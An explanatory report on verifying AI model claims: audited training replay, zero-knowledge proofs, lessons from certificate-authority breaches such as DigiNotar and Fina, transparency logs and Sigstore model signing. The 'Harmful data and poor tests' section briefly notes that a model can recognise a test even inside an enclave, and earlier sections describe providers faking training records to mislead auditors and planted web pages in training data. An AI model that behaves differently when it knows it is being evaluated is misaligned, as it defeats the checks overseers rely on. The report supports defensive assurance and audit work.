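Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of catching tampering by checking suspicious steps first. The provider's records include the loss, which measures the model's error, and the size of each update to the weights. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are and uses about 80% of its checks on the top 15%. To measure the benefit, the researchers tampered with 100-step training runs of a 1.5-billion-weight model. They calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of checking a tampered step, then timed audits of that size on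 an untampered run.

| Tampering | Random checks needed | Guided checks needed | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights, so quadrupling it tends to make a step stand out. The skipped updates didn't stand out, and because none ranked in the top 15%, most of the guided checks went to the wrong steps.

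The savings are also a best case. The researchers set the number of checks knowing what tampering had occurred, which a real auditor would not know. The provider also writes the figures that guide the auditor. When the researchers replaced the figures at the tampered steps of a 200-step run with ordinary-looking ones, the guided method needed 92 checks, while random sampling still needed 74. An auditor who expects the provider to fake the figures would do better to choose steps at random.

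In a full demonstration on a model with seven billion weights, the researchers planted three violations in a 100-step run. The auditor sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of size zero but the replay gave about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time, even though it stopped early. Some of that time went to loading the model and replaying steps more than once.

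Producing this evidence also slows training for the provider. Keeping records and making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slowed training of the seven-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. *OPEN-1B* (2026) shows the effect of doing this for an entire base model. The model's developers published a hash for every training step, and their software gives identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. But the software's core operations ran several times slower than the standard ones. Partly for this reason, they trained on about a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model did worse on benchmarks.

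Other researchers accept an approximate match so that checking takes fewer resources. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the quantities that determine each update, and tolerates differences within a boundary found by experiment. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replay, and reports tests on models with up to two billion weights. Its method can also establish whether particular data was used in training, which matters because a developer can omit a dataset from a provenance claim.

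Replay doesn't require trusting a chip maker's key, but the auditor needs matching hardware and access to the weights, checkpoints and training examples. That suits a client who supplied the data and will own the resulting model. Larkfield would probably refuse to show all of this to a company that only wants to fine-tune Heron. It might show an independent auditor, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor, and Xia and colleagues leave collusion between auditor and provider out of scope. Even an honest audit establishes only that the replayed parts of training match the records.

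### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Larkfield could use one to prove that Heron's secret weights produce a certain score on certain prompts, and the verifier would learn nothing more about the weights.

Larkfield first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then expresses the whole computation as equations between whole numbers. Additions and multiplications translate directly. For other functions, Larkfield proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The proof system combines the equations into polynomials so that, if there is an error anywhere, two polynomials that should be identical will almost certainly differ.

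The verifier doesn't have to compare the polynomials in full. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier picks a point at random from a set *F*, a false claim passes with probability at most

*d* / |*F*|.

The degrees in these systems are small and *F* has about 2²⁵⁴ members, so the chance is negligible. Larkfield reveals only what the verifier needs, and the commitment stops it from changing the weights to suit the chosen point. A hash function usually supplies the random choices, so Larkfield can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

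The verifier therefore has to trust the mathematics, including the assumption that no computer can solve certain problems in reasonable time, and the software that implements it. No auditor sees the weights and no hardware vendor signs anything, but the prover has to do a great deal of extra computation.

Some systems prove how a model was trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to prove that a model came from a public starting model, by a declared training program, using only examples from a dataset the trainer has committed to. The trainer draws each batch by a rule that the verifier can check, proves each update, and combines all the proofs into one. The proof can also show that the trainer kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of medical texts, without revealing which texts were used. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds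 of proving per step. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes, and anyone can verify it in less than a fifth of a second.

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer proving times. Proving one training step took 122 seconds for a model with three billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that rate, proving 200 steps would take about 7 to 14 hours. But each step used a single training example, while fine-tuners normally use batches. Xia and colleagues, for instance, used 32 examples per step. If proving time grew in proportion to batch size, the same 200 steps would take roughly 9 to 18 days.

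Liao and colleagues describe their system as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning. For the smallest model they proved, they report 122 seconds with their system and 0.89 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, a factor of about 137, which is closer to two orders of magnitude. Verification took less than four seconds for every model.

Both systems limit the computation needed by proving only the training of a LoRA adapter. They could support an insurance software firm's claim about its own fine-tuning, but not Larkfield's claim about how it trained Heron, because that training took far more steps and changed every weight. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proves only that the fine-tuned weights stay within set limits of the originals, not how they were trained.

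*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving how a finished model performs. The name stands for a zero-knowledge "proof of training", but the proof doesn't cover the training process. The auditor chooses a measure and a passing range, the developer commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts. The developer computes the score and proves that the committed weights produced it. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test after seeing it.

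The time needed to produce and check a proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues put the proving time at 131 seconds and verification at under half a second. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with only ten million weights.

The 131 seconds is an estimate, which the researchers made by timing the main operations separately on synthetic data and adding up the results. It excludes the commitment, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for this model, although the developer can reuse it in later audits. At 131 seconds per block of 512 tokens, 100,000 tokens of test material would take about seven hours to prove.

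The default score is a loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a given text. An auditor could use it to check whether Heron assigns a high probability to refusals, but this isn't the same as observing Heron refuse. The proof also applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. A deployer who loads the original file needs another reason to think the two behave alike, as with the quantized model in the enclave.

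### Harmful data and poor tests

All three methods check that a computation took place as described, but not whether it was a good idea. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a weather report. A trusted computer can prove that it fetched a report of rain in New York from a certain website, but not that it is raining there.

None of the three methods would expose planted pages in Larkfield's web text either. Xia and colleagues treat harmful data in the agreed dataset as outside their system's scope, and they included it in their simulations only as a control.

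Running a test correctly in an enclave likewise does not show that the test is good. The test may be repetitive, and a model that can recognise a test can still do so inside an enclave. Liang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that their certificate is evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of safety or fitness for a particular use.

Someone therefore has to judge the data and the test, and secrecy makes this harder. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test in advance, and the developer never sees it. Deployers can't see it either, so they can't tell whether the 500 prompts were any good and have to trust whoever chose them. In Liang and colleagues' system, the test texts are public, so anyone who checks the proof can also read them. But a developer can train its next model on those texts, so the auditor needs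 new ones each time.

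## Who signs the claims, and how certificate authorities have failed

A deployer who can't see a model's training data, or the prompts in a secret test, has to rely on whoever signs the claim. Browsers have relied on certificate authorities in much the same way since the 1990s. Some have failed badly, and investigators, courts and root programs have published detailed accounts of the failures.

### The DigiNotar breach

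DigiNotar, which began as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, sold certificates for websites, Dutch government services and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. An intruder took over its systems and used them to sign certificates for other people's websites. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the intrusion to the summer of 2011.

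| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder gets into web servers at the edge of the network |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the inner network, which holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The first rogue certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers rogue certificates and revokes those it knows of |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the rogue Google certificate |
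| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar made the July discovery partly by luck. A routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records had stopped working, and when staff got it running again, it showed a mismatch. By the end of July the company thought it had contained the incident, but it had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. Chrome warned the Gmail user 40 days after the first discovery, and only because Google had built an extra check into the browser for its own sites' certificates.

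By then someone had been using the certificate for weeks to pose as Google and intercept traffic. Browsers had asked DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid, and Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses among the requests, 95% of them in Iran. This count only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. The checks didn't protect them because DigiNotar had no record of the certificate's serial number, and its server normally answered "good" for numbers it had no record of (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*).

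Fox-IT identified at least 531 rogue certificates. They carried names belonging to Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and several rival certificate authorities.

### Why DigiNotar could not clear its other certificates

After a break-in, an authority needs a reliable list of what it signed so that it can revoke only the forgeries.

DigiNotar had no such list. The intruder had full control of all eight servers that ran its CAs. The logs were on the same servers, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had deleted or altered records. Suspicious entries might still be evidence of unauthorized activity, but investigators could not rule it out when they found none.

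DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate device, and each key could be used only after someone activated it with a smartcard. This could have narrowed the damage, but DigiNotar had no record of when its staff had used the cards, except for one that had reportedly stayed in a vault. Some servers had also been signing revocation lists automatically, so their keys must have been active and within the intruder's reach.

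Certificates dated before the break-in were no safer. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the court that later heard an appeal by DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee, pointed out that the intruder could choose the date on a forgery. Fox-IT thought the software might even have let the intruder copy a genuine certificate, with the same serial number and dates but a different key.

The trustee objected that the logs on the server for legal signatures looked intact, but the court answered that the intruder could have replaced them with older copies. Frantzen (2011) reports in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* that the regulator counted about 4,200 certificates for these signatures. DigiNotar had to revoke them all, although nobody had proved that the intruder had forged any of them.

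In the court's view, a secure central log on a separate system would have prevented this uncertainty. Certificate Transparency, a later system of public logs, keeps the record outside the certificate authority.

The same thing could happen to Larkfield, the developer of Heron. If Larkfield kept its signing key and its only record of signed claims on the same machines, one break-in would cast doubt on every claim it had ever made, including the true ones. Anyone with the weights could hash them and rerun a public test, but that wouldn't restore trust in the claims about training.

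### The audits DigiNotar passed

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audited DigiNotar. An early PwC report on DigiNotar's extended validation certificates, signed by de Bruijn (2008), included a warning that errors or fraud might go undetected. On 1 November 2010, PwC certified that DigiNotar's management system met two European standards (PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2010). The certificate was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks. The intruder got in less than eight months after the certification.

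Prins found that all the CA servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one username and password gave access to them all, and the password was easy to crack. He also found that the servers had no antivirus software and that the company had no secure central log. The trustee told the Dutch regulator, OPTA, that the auditors had never raised the shared domain or the missing log. OPTA's *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) rejects this defence because an auditor's silence about a security measure doesn't show that the measure is adequate. OPTA also said it would have found DigiNotar's systems inadequate even without the break-in.

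Yet under Dutch law, a valid certificate from an approved auditor had created a presumption that DigiNotar met the legal requirements. PwC withdrew its certificate on 21 September, more than three weeks after the breach became public, citing DigiNotar's bankruptcy.

In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a thread on Mozilla's security mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PwC's audits. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, suggested that either the audit standard was too weak to catch DigiNotar's flaws, DigiNotar had hidden them, or PwC had done its job badly. Participants couldn't determine which from the short public statement they had, and Schultze wondered whether Mozilla should have required more of the audit documents from the start.

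### A reseller, a support desk and a partner company

Comodo allowed some resellers to approve certificate requests themselves. In March 2011, an attacker broke into an Italian reseller's account and obtained nine certificates for seven domains, including addresses belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. The attacker did this without stealing Comodo's signing keys, because Comodo signed what the reseller's account approved. Fox-IT later found a script on one of DigiNotar's servers containing the same Persian slogan that the Comodo attacker had left.

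DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, had a similar problem with its support desk in April 2026. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarises the incident report that DigiCert filed with Mozilla. An attacker posing as a customer sent support staff a program disguised as a screenshot. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth worked. DigiCert found the infected computer the next day, cleaned it and concluded that it had contained the attack. But it had missed a second infected computer, which didn't have the security software.

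The support staff could view the codes that customers use to collect the certificates they order. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that such a code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate. The attacker collected 27 code-signing certificates, which Windows uses to identify the company that published a program, and used them to sign malware in the names of real companies.

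Outsiders who had seen the malware reported 11 of the certificates, and their reports led DigiCert to the second computer. By 17 April the company had revoked all 27 and, as a precaution, another 33. These are DigiCert's own figures. Antipov (2026) puts the number of stolen signatures at 75 in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*. DigiCert's notice to customers, *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), mentions only "a limited number" of certificates, and the details were available only in its report to Mozilla.

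In the third case there was no attacker. The Japanese authority SECOM had a root that Chrome accepted and a newer one that Chrome didn't. Under the newer root were two CAs run by another company, Japan Registry Services (JPRS). In April 2025 SECOM's accepted root signed a cross-certificate for the newer one, just as ISRG Root X1 did for Root YR. This completed a chain:

site's certificate ← JPRS's CA ← SECOM's new root ← SECOM's accepted root

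Chrome now accepted certificates from two CAs that Google had never approved. Before signing, SECOM had confirmed to Google that it owned both roots, but it hadn't mentioned the JPRS CAs beneath them. SECOM's *Missing Prior Notification and Approval for a Cross-Certificate* attributes the mistake to a review that looked only at the two roots. Google's staff noticed 16 months later. By then, the two CAs had issued 53,962 certificates through the new chain, though SECOM found nothing wrong with any of them.

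An authority can also follow its procedures and still sign a false certificate. In September 2026, attackers hijacked the registries for domains ending in .gh, .sl and .as, which let them pass the test for control of any domain under them. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) reports at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names, 11 from Let's Encrypt and one from ZeroSSL. Google had no reason to think either authority had done anything wrong.

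### 141 incident reports

Most failures are more mundane than these. Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's CA program, used AI to help him review 141 incident reports from January and February 2026, of which 76 were still open. His list also includes reports opened in 2024 and 2025. Wilson (2026) found that authorities had mostly published wrong or late information about their own operations, or failed to build a written rule into the software that issues certificates. Few problems came from weak cryptography or reckless behaviour.

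A week later, Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, sorted 75 incidents by type. Nineteen were audit findings, 14 were failures to disclose something and 17 were misissuances of various kinds. Several authorities had left their contact details out of a shared database.

This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only problems that somebody noticed and reported. The DigiNotar intrusion would have been missing from such a list until the end of August. Still, Mozilla can do this kind of study because authorities have to publish their mistakes in one place and a common format. Companies that evaluate AI models have no comparable shared record.

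### The weakest issuer

DigiNotar was a small company, yet its failure exposed users of Google. Without name constraints, any CA that a browser accepts can sign for any domain. Suppose a browser accepts *n* authorities, and each has an independent chance *q* of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has a breach is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each of 100 authorities independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. Google can't protect itself by choosing a careful authority. It runs its own, Google Trust Services, which had issued all the other recent certificates that The Hacker News found for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as, but the attackers got theirs from a different authority.

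Claims about a model's integrity need not have this weakness. A deployer can accept only signatures made with Larkfield's key as proof of which files are Heron, so a break-in at another developer doesn't affect that check.

Safety claims are more vulnerable, because several evaluators could reasonably test the same model. If a deployer accepts any of 20 evaluators, Larkfield can hire the most lenient one to test Heron, whereas an attacker on the web has to break into or trick the weakest certificate authority. A deployer could accept fewer evaluators, or require favourable results from two that it chooses itself.

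Delegation makes the group of issuers larger than it looks. Browser makers that accepted Comodo also accepted the judgement of its resellers, probably without knowing who they were. An AI evaluator may likewise hire contractors to write prompts or grade answers. If two countries' AI institutes agreed to recognise each other's evaluations, the agreement would work like a cross-certificate. A deployer that trusted one institute would also rely on the other and its contractors. SECOM now has to check the whole hierarchy before it signs for another CA, and institutes would need to make the same check before entering such an agreement.

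### Who pays

Commercial certificate authorities are paid by website owners, not by the people who rely on the certificates. This does limited harm for ordinary certificates, because software checks whether an applicant controls a domain, and Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free. Payment matters more when an authority has to use judgement or do something the customer dislikes. In 2024 a DigiCert customer obtained a court order to stop DigiCert from revoking the customer's certificates on schedule. A later complaint on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Threat of legal action to stifle Bugzilla discourse*, quotes a commenter's fear that other customers would copy the tactic.

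Auditors have a similar conflict of interest. In the thread that Schultze started, Mozilla's Lucas Adamski complained that many auditors dig only deep enough to look thorough, without causing serious "problems". He proposed that Mozilla stop accepting an auditor's reports after a client it had passed was breached, which might make auditors care about more than repeat business. The ban would last six months after the first such breach, a year after the second and for life after the third.

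A safety evaluation is almost all judgement, so the conflict is likely to be worse for models. Google also has a reason to look for false certificates for google.com, because they harm Google. Nobody is in that position for Heron, since a false safety claim about it helps Larkfield, the company that knows it best.

### Four candidate issuers

The developer is the obvious issuer for claims about its files and its training, because no outsider saw them in full. It also knows the model's safety in the most detail, but it has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. It may keep quiet when something goes wrong, since its sales depend on its reputation.

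A paid evaluator can bring specialists and experience with many developers' models, and a dishonest report would hurt its standing with all its clients. But if Larkfield pays the fee, sets the scope and controls access to Heron, the evaluator has reasons not to test too rigorously. The evaluator also becomes a target for attackers, because it might hold unreleased weights and a collection of prompts that work against them. In November 2026 DigiCert disclosed that an outsider had got into one of its business databases. The data included customers' passports and driver's licences, according to *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026).

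A model hub receives every upload, so it could run the same tests on all of them and attest exactly which file it served. This is close to what Let's Encrypt does, and it would also suit claims that software can check using few resources. With millions of repositories, a hub can't study each model in depth. It also wants developers to keep uploading, so it may be reluctant to put a bad result on a popular model's page. If the hub also decided whose claims to display, it would be judging its own work. Google has a similar double role because it owns both a certificate authority and the Chrome Root Program, but its authority has to file public incident reports like any other, and Wilson's list includes one.

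A public institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't need developers' fees and may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. I expect a government would be the best issuer of claims about those dangers. But governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, and an institute without legal powers depends on developers for access. The problem can also fall outside the institute's remit. OPTA supervised DigiNotar's certificates for legal signatures but not its website certificates, which the attacker used against people in Iran.

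### Accrediting AI evaluators

Several recent proposals would have someone check the evaluators. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could then have used a model's certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on how thorough an audit is and defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

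Those levels would address one of the difficulties Mozilla's list had with PwC, because a deployer that saw only a short statement could at least tell how thoroughly the auditor had checked. The auditor would still have an interest in being hired again.

Accreditation alone is weak protection. The Dutch Accreditation Council supervised PwC's certification business, and PwC certified DigiNotar, yet an easily cracked password still gave access to every CA server. The legal benefit in SB 813 resembles the Dutch presumption of compliance and would give developers a reason to seek out the most lenient designated body. The state would therefore have to be willing to withdraw a designation, and courts would need room to examine whether a certified developer had actually complied, as OPTA did with DigiNotar.

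Changing who pays may help more. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

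A similar scheme for AI would need a fund that developers pay into but don't control, and a second evaluator with the same access as the first. Repeating a smokestack reading is fairly simple, because inspectors agree on what they are measuring. But two honest evaluators could test Heron with different prompts and reach different conclusions, so whoever ran the scheme would first have to decide which disagreements count as errors.

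## Public logs of certificates and of model claims

DigiNotar kept its logs where the intruder could alter them. A transparency log avoids this problem because it is public. Its operator can add entries, but anyone who has kept a short summary of an earlier version can detect a removal or a change. Certificate authorities now send billions of certificates a year to such logs. The open-source project Sigstore runs a log for software signatures that also accepts signatures on AI models.

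### A tree of hashes

These logs store their entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has eight entries, and entry 3 is Larkfield's signed claim about Heron. The log hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes, *A* to *H*. It then hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left:

*AB* = hash(*A*, *B*), *CD* = hash(*C*, *D*), *EF* = hash(*E*, *F*), *GH* = hash(*G*, *H*)

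*ABCD* = hash(*AB*, *CD*), *EFGH* = hash(*EF*, *GH*)

root = hash(*ABCD*, *EFGH*)

Changing one letter of Larkfield's claim would change *C*, and with it *CD*, *ABCD* and the root, so the root works as a snapshot of the whole log. The operator signs the root, so the operator can't later deny having published it.

A deployer with a copy of the claim and the signed root can check that the claim is in the log without downloading the other seven entries. The log sends three hashes: *D*, *AB* and *EFGH*. The deployer hashes the claim to get *C*, combines it with *D* to get *CD*, combines that with *AB* to get *ABCD*, and combines that with *EFGH*. If the result equals the signed root, the claim is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof.

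Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. If each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories had one entry, a proof would need about 22 hashes, because 2.9 million lies between 2²¹ and 2²². At 32 bytes each, those hashes would take up 704 bytes, compared with about 93 megabytes for a full list of the entries' hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a monitor, a party that reads the log to find entries that shouldn't be there, saved the root, hash(*ABCD*, *EF*), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight entries, and its operator sends the monitor *ABCD*, *EF* and *GH*. The monitor combines *ABCD* and *EF* and checks the result against the root it saved. It then combines *EF* with *GH* to get *EFGH*, combines *ABCD* with that, and checks the result against the new root. If both match, the first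 six entries are unchanged and still in the same order. If the operator had removed Larkfield's claim, it could not feasibly find three hashes that pass both checks.

This works only if somebody saved the old root. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* warns that otherwise an operator could alter an entry and recalculate the entire tree, and nobody would be able to tell.

### Certificate Transparency

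Certificate Transparency, the web's response to the DigiNotar hack, adds several steps to the way an authority issues a certificate:

1. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, then creates a precertificate. This has all the details of the future certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time. The Certificate Transparency project gives the usual limit as 24 hours.
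3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps as well as the certificate chain.
5. Monitors regularly download the new entries, check that the log is consistent with its earlier versions, and alert domain owners to certificates for their names.

Browsers make the system work by refusing certificates without enough timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two timestamps for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, signed by at least two different operators. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android that November (Mozilla, 2025, *Firefox for Android Release Notes*). Chrome stops enforcing its rule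 if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, so that old copies of the browser don't reject certificates because their timestamps come from new logs.

Enforcement also catches careless authorities. In December 2025 Andrew Ayer, whose company runs a monitoring service, identified 16 that had issued certificates some or all major browsers would reject. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) explains that most had used logs that Apple or Google did not yet list as usable. When customers installed these certificates, visitors to their sites saw an error page in the browsers that rejected them.

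At that time, an authority could skip the logs without breaking any root program's rules if its customer didn't need the certificate to work in browsers. Chrome's root program has since required authorities to send every certificate to at least one log by 15 June 2026, according to a DigiCert notice (2026).

Certificate Transparency makes misissuance detectable but does not prevent it. A log accepts a precertificate whether or not the applicant controls the domain, and its timestamp means only that the entry will become public. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that a log entry does not guarantee that the certificate is "good". A domain owner who checks the log can find a false certificate and hold the authority to account. An attacker can use the certificate for up to a day before the entry has to appear, and then until the owner notices it and gets browsers to reject it.

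### Logs that show different contents

A dishonest log operator could help an attacker by keeping two trees, one with the false certificate and one without it to show to monitors. Each tree would pass its own inclusion and consistency checks. To detect the second tree, someone would have to compare a root from each. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had cheated.

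According to *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026), researchers have designed "gossip" protocols for exchanging roots, but nobody has standardised or deployed them for Certificate Transparency. An operator could also cheat more simply by signing a timestamp for an entry and never adding it to the log. Chrome checks only a small proportion of the timestamps it receives against the logs.

Requiring two operators makes both tricks harder, since the attacker needs two dishonest logs. But the authority chooses among the approved logs, so a corrupt authority could choose corrupt ones. Kong and colleagues count only six log operators, and 13 organisations that run monitors. They propose that monitors compare the versions of the logs they receive and jointly sign the one they agree on, which browsers would then fetch. Their basic prototype supports 32 monitors and tolerates up to eight corrupt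 ones.

### The Fina certificates

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Some devices connect to it over an encrypted link and check for a certificate that names 1.1.1.1. An attacker who had a false certificate for that address and could intercept a device's traffic could answer its lookups and send its user to the wrong sites.

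The Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The dates below come mainly from Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
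| 1 September 2025 | Someone posts about a possible false certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 and 3 September | Cloudflare receives two private reports and mishandles both |
| 3 September | Youfu Zhang reports three certificates on Mozilla's security mailing list; Cloudflare reacts to a mailing-list report and opens an investigation |
| 4 September | Fina revokes the last three certificates |

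Fina itself sent the certificates to the logs. The entries listed in *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) were precertificates, which authorities normally log before they sign the final version. The evidence was therefore almost certainly public from about the day of issue, but more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public report.

Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before anyone complained, five of them within minutes. The other three were still valid when Zhang wrote, including one from May. Fina said it had been testing its issuing process and had entered the wrong addresses. It also told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

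Windows and the Edge browser were exposed because Microsoft's root program trusted Fina. Microsoft began blocking the certificates within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare, which also contacted an EU trust service provider that accepted Fina's certificates. Google, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina in their default lists, and Mozilla's Ben Wilson confirmed on the mailing list that Firefox had never trusted it.

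A log is of little use if the person who could recognise a false entry never sees it. Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice the false certificates, because it operates logs and sells its customers alerts about such certificates. But its alert system ignored certificates for numerical addresses. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains, because it had too many names and legitimate certificates for its staff to keep up with reviewing alerts by hand.

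The logs were still useful once somebody checked them. Within about a day of Zhang's report, others on the mailing list had searched Fina's past certificates and found one for an Oracle address and more for private network addresses and domain names containing spaces. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on web security, argues that many such errors would have stayed hidden without the logs, and that logging may have discouraged attackers we don't know about. It also points out that attackers can read the logs to find the authorities that make the most mistakes.

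This discovery also involved some luck. Most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 for encrypted lookups don't require timestamps from a log, so those that trusted Fina would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. A deployer that wants to benefit from a log of model claims should therefore refuse any claim that isn't in the log.

### How Sigstore signs a model

Sigstore's usual procedure avoids keeping a private key for years. The model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), known as OMS, adapts Sigstore's signatures to models that consist of many large files. If Larkfield used both to sign Heron, the process would be as follows:

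1. The signing tool hashes every file in Heron's folder, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces that the model can process. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
2. A Larkfield employee logs in to an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves control of the account. An automated training system can do this with an account of its own.
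3. The tool generates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and sends the details to Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, which returns an inclusion proof. Larkfield no longer needs the private key.
5. Larkfield uploads Heron together with a small file that contains the manifest, the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proof.

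A deployer downloads all of this and tells its software which identity to expect. The software checks the certificate, the signature and the inclusion proof, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The certificate will have expired by then, but the log entry shows that Larkfield signed while the certificate was valid. If a hub offers the same weights in several formats, the deployer needs to check only the files it will use. Anyone who fine-tunes Heron has to sign the new files separately, and can add a reference to Heron's record.

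A certificate that expires after ten minutes is of little use to a thief, but anyone who takes over Larkfield's account can get a new one in Larkfield's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. They also suggest that a hub could act as the identity provider. This would be convenient for publishers, but it could let an attacker with a stolen login sign models as well as upload them. The attacker would still have to leave an entry in the log, where Larkfield could find it.

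The deployer also has to specify the right identity. An impostor called "Larkfeild" could follow every step correctly, and a deployer that accepted any valid signature would load the impostor's model.

Sigstore's protection against a dishonest log is weaker than the web's. Cosign, its main tool for signing software, requires proof from only one log, whereas browsers require timestamps from at least two operators. Other programs can require proof from more logs, but Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a Sigstore verification library, which counted entries instead of logs. One compromised log could therefore supply several entries and satisfy a rule meant to require several logs.

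An OMS signature may not be in a log, because the format also accepts ordinary keys and a company's own certificates, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. These options make the format easier for companies to adopt, but a deployer still has to check whether a signature has a log entry. The format mainly covers integrity claims for now, but Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for details such as training data.

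### How many models have signatures

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves. Studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its models had such signatures. Those studies counted this older kind of signature, so they provide little evidence about the use of OMS.

NVIDIA has gone much further in its own model catalogue, NGC. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model it has published there since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. But NVIDIA controls both the models and the catalogue, so it didn't have to persuade millions of other people to change their habits.

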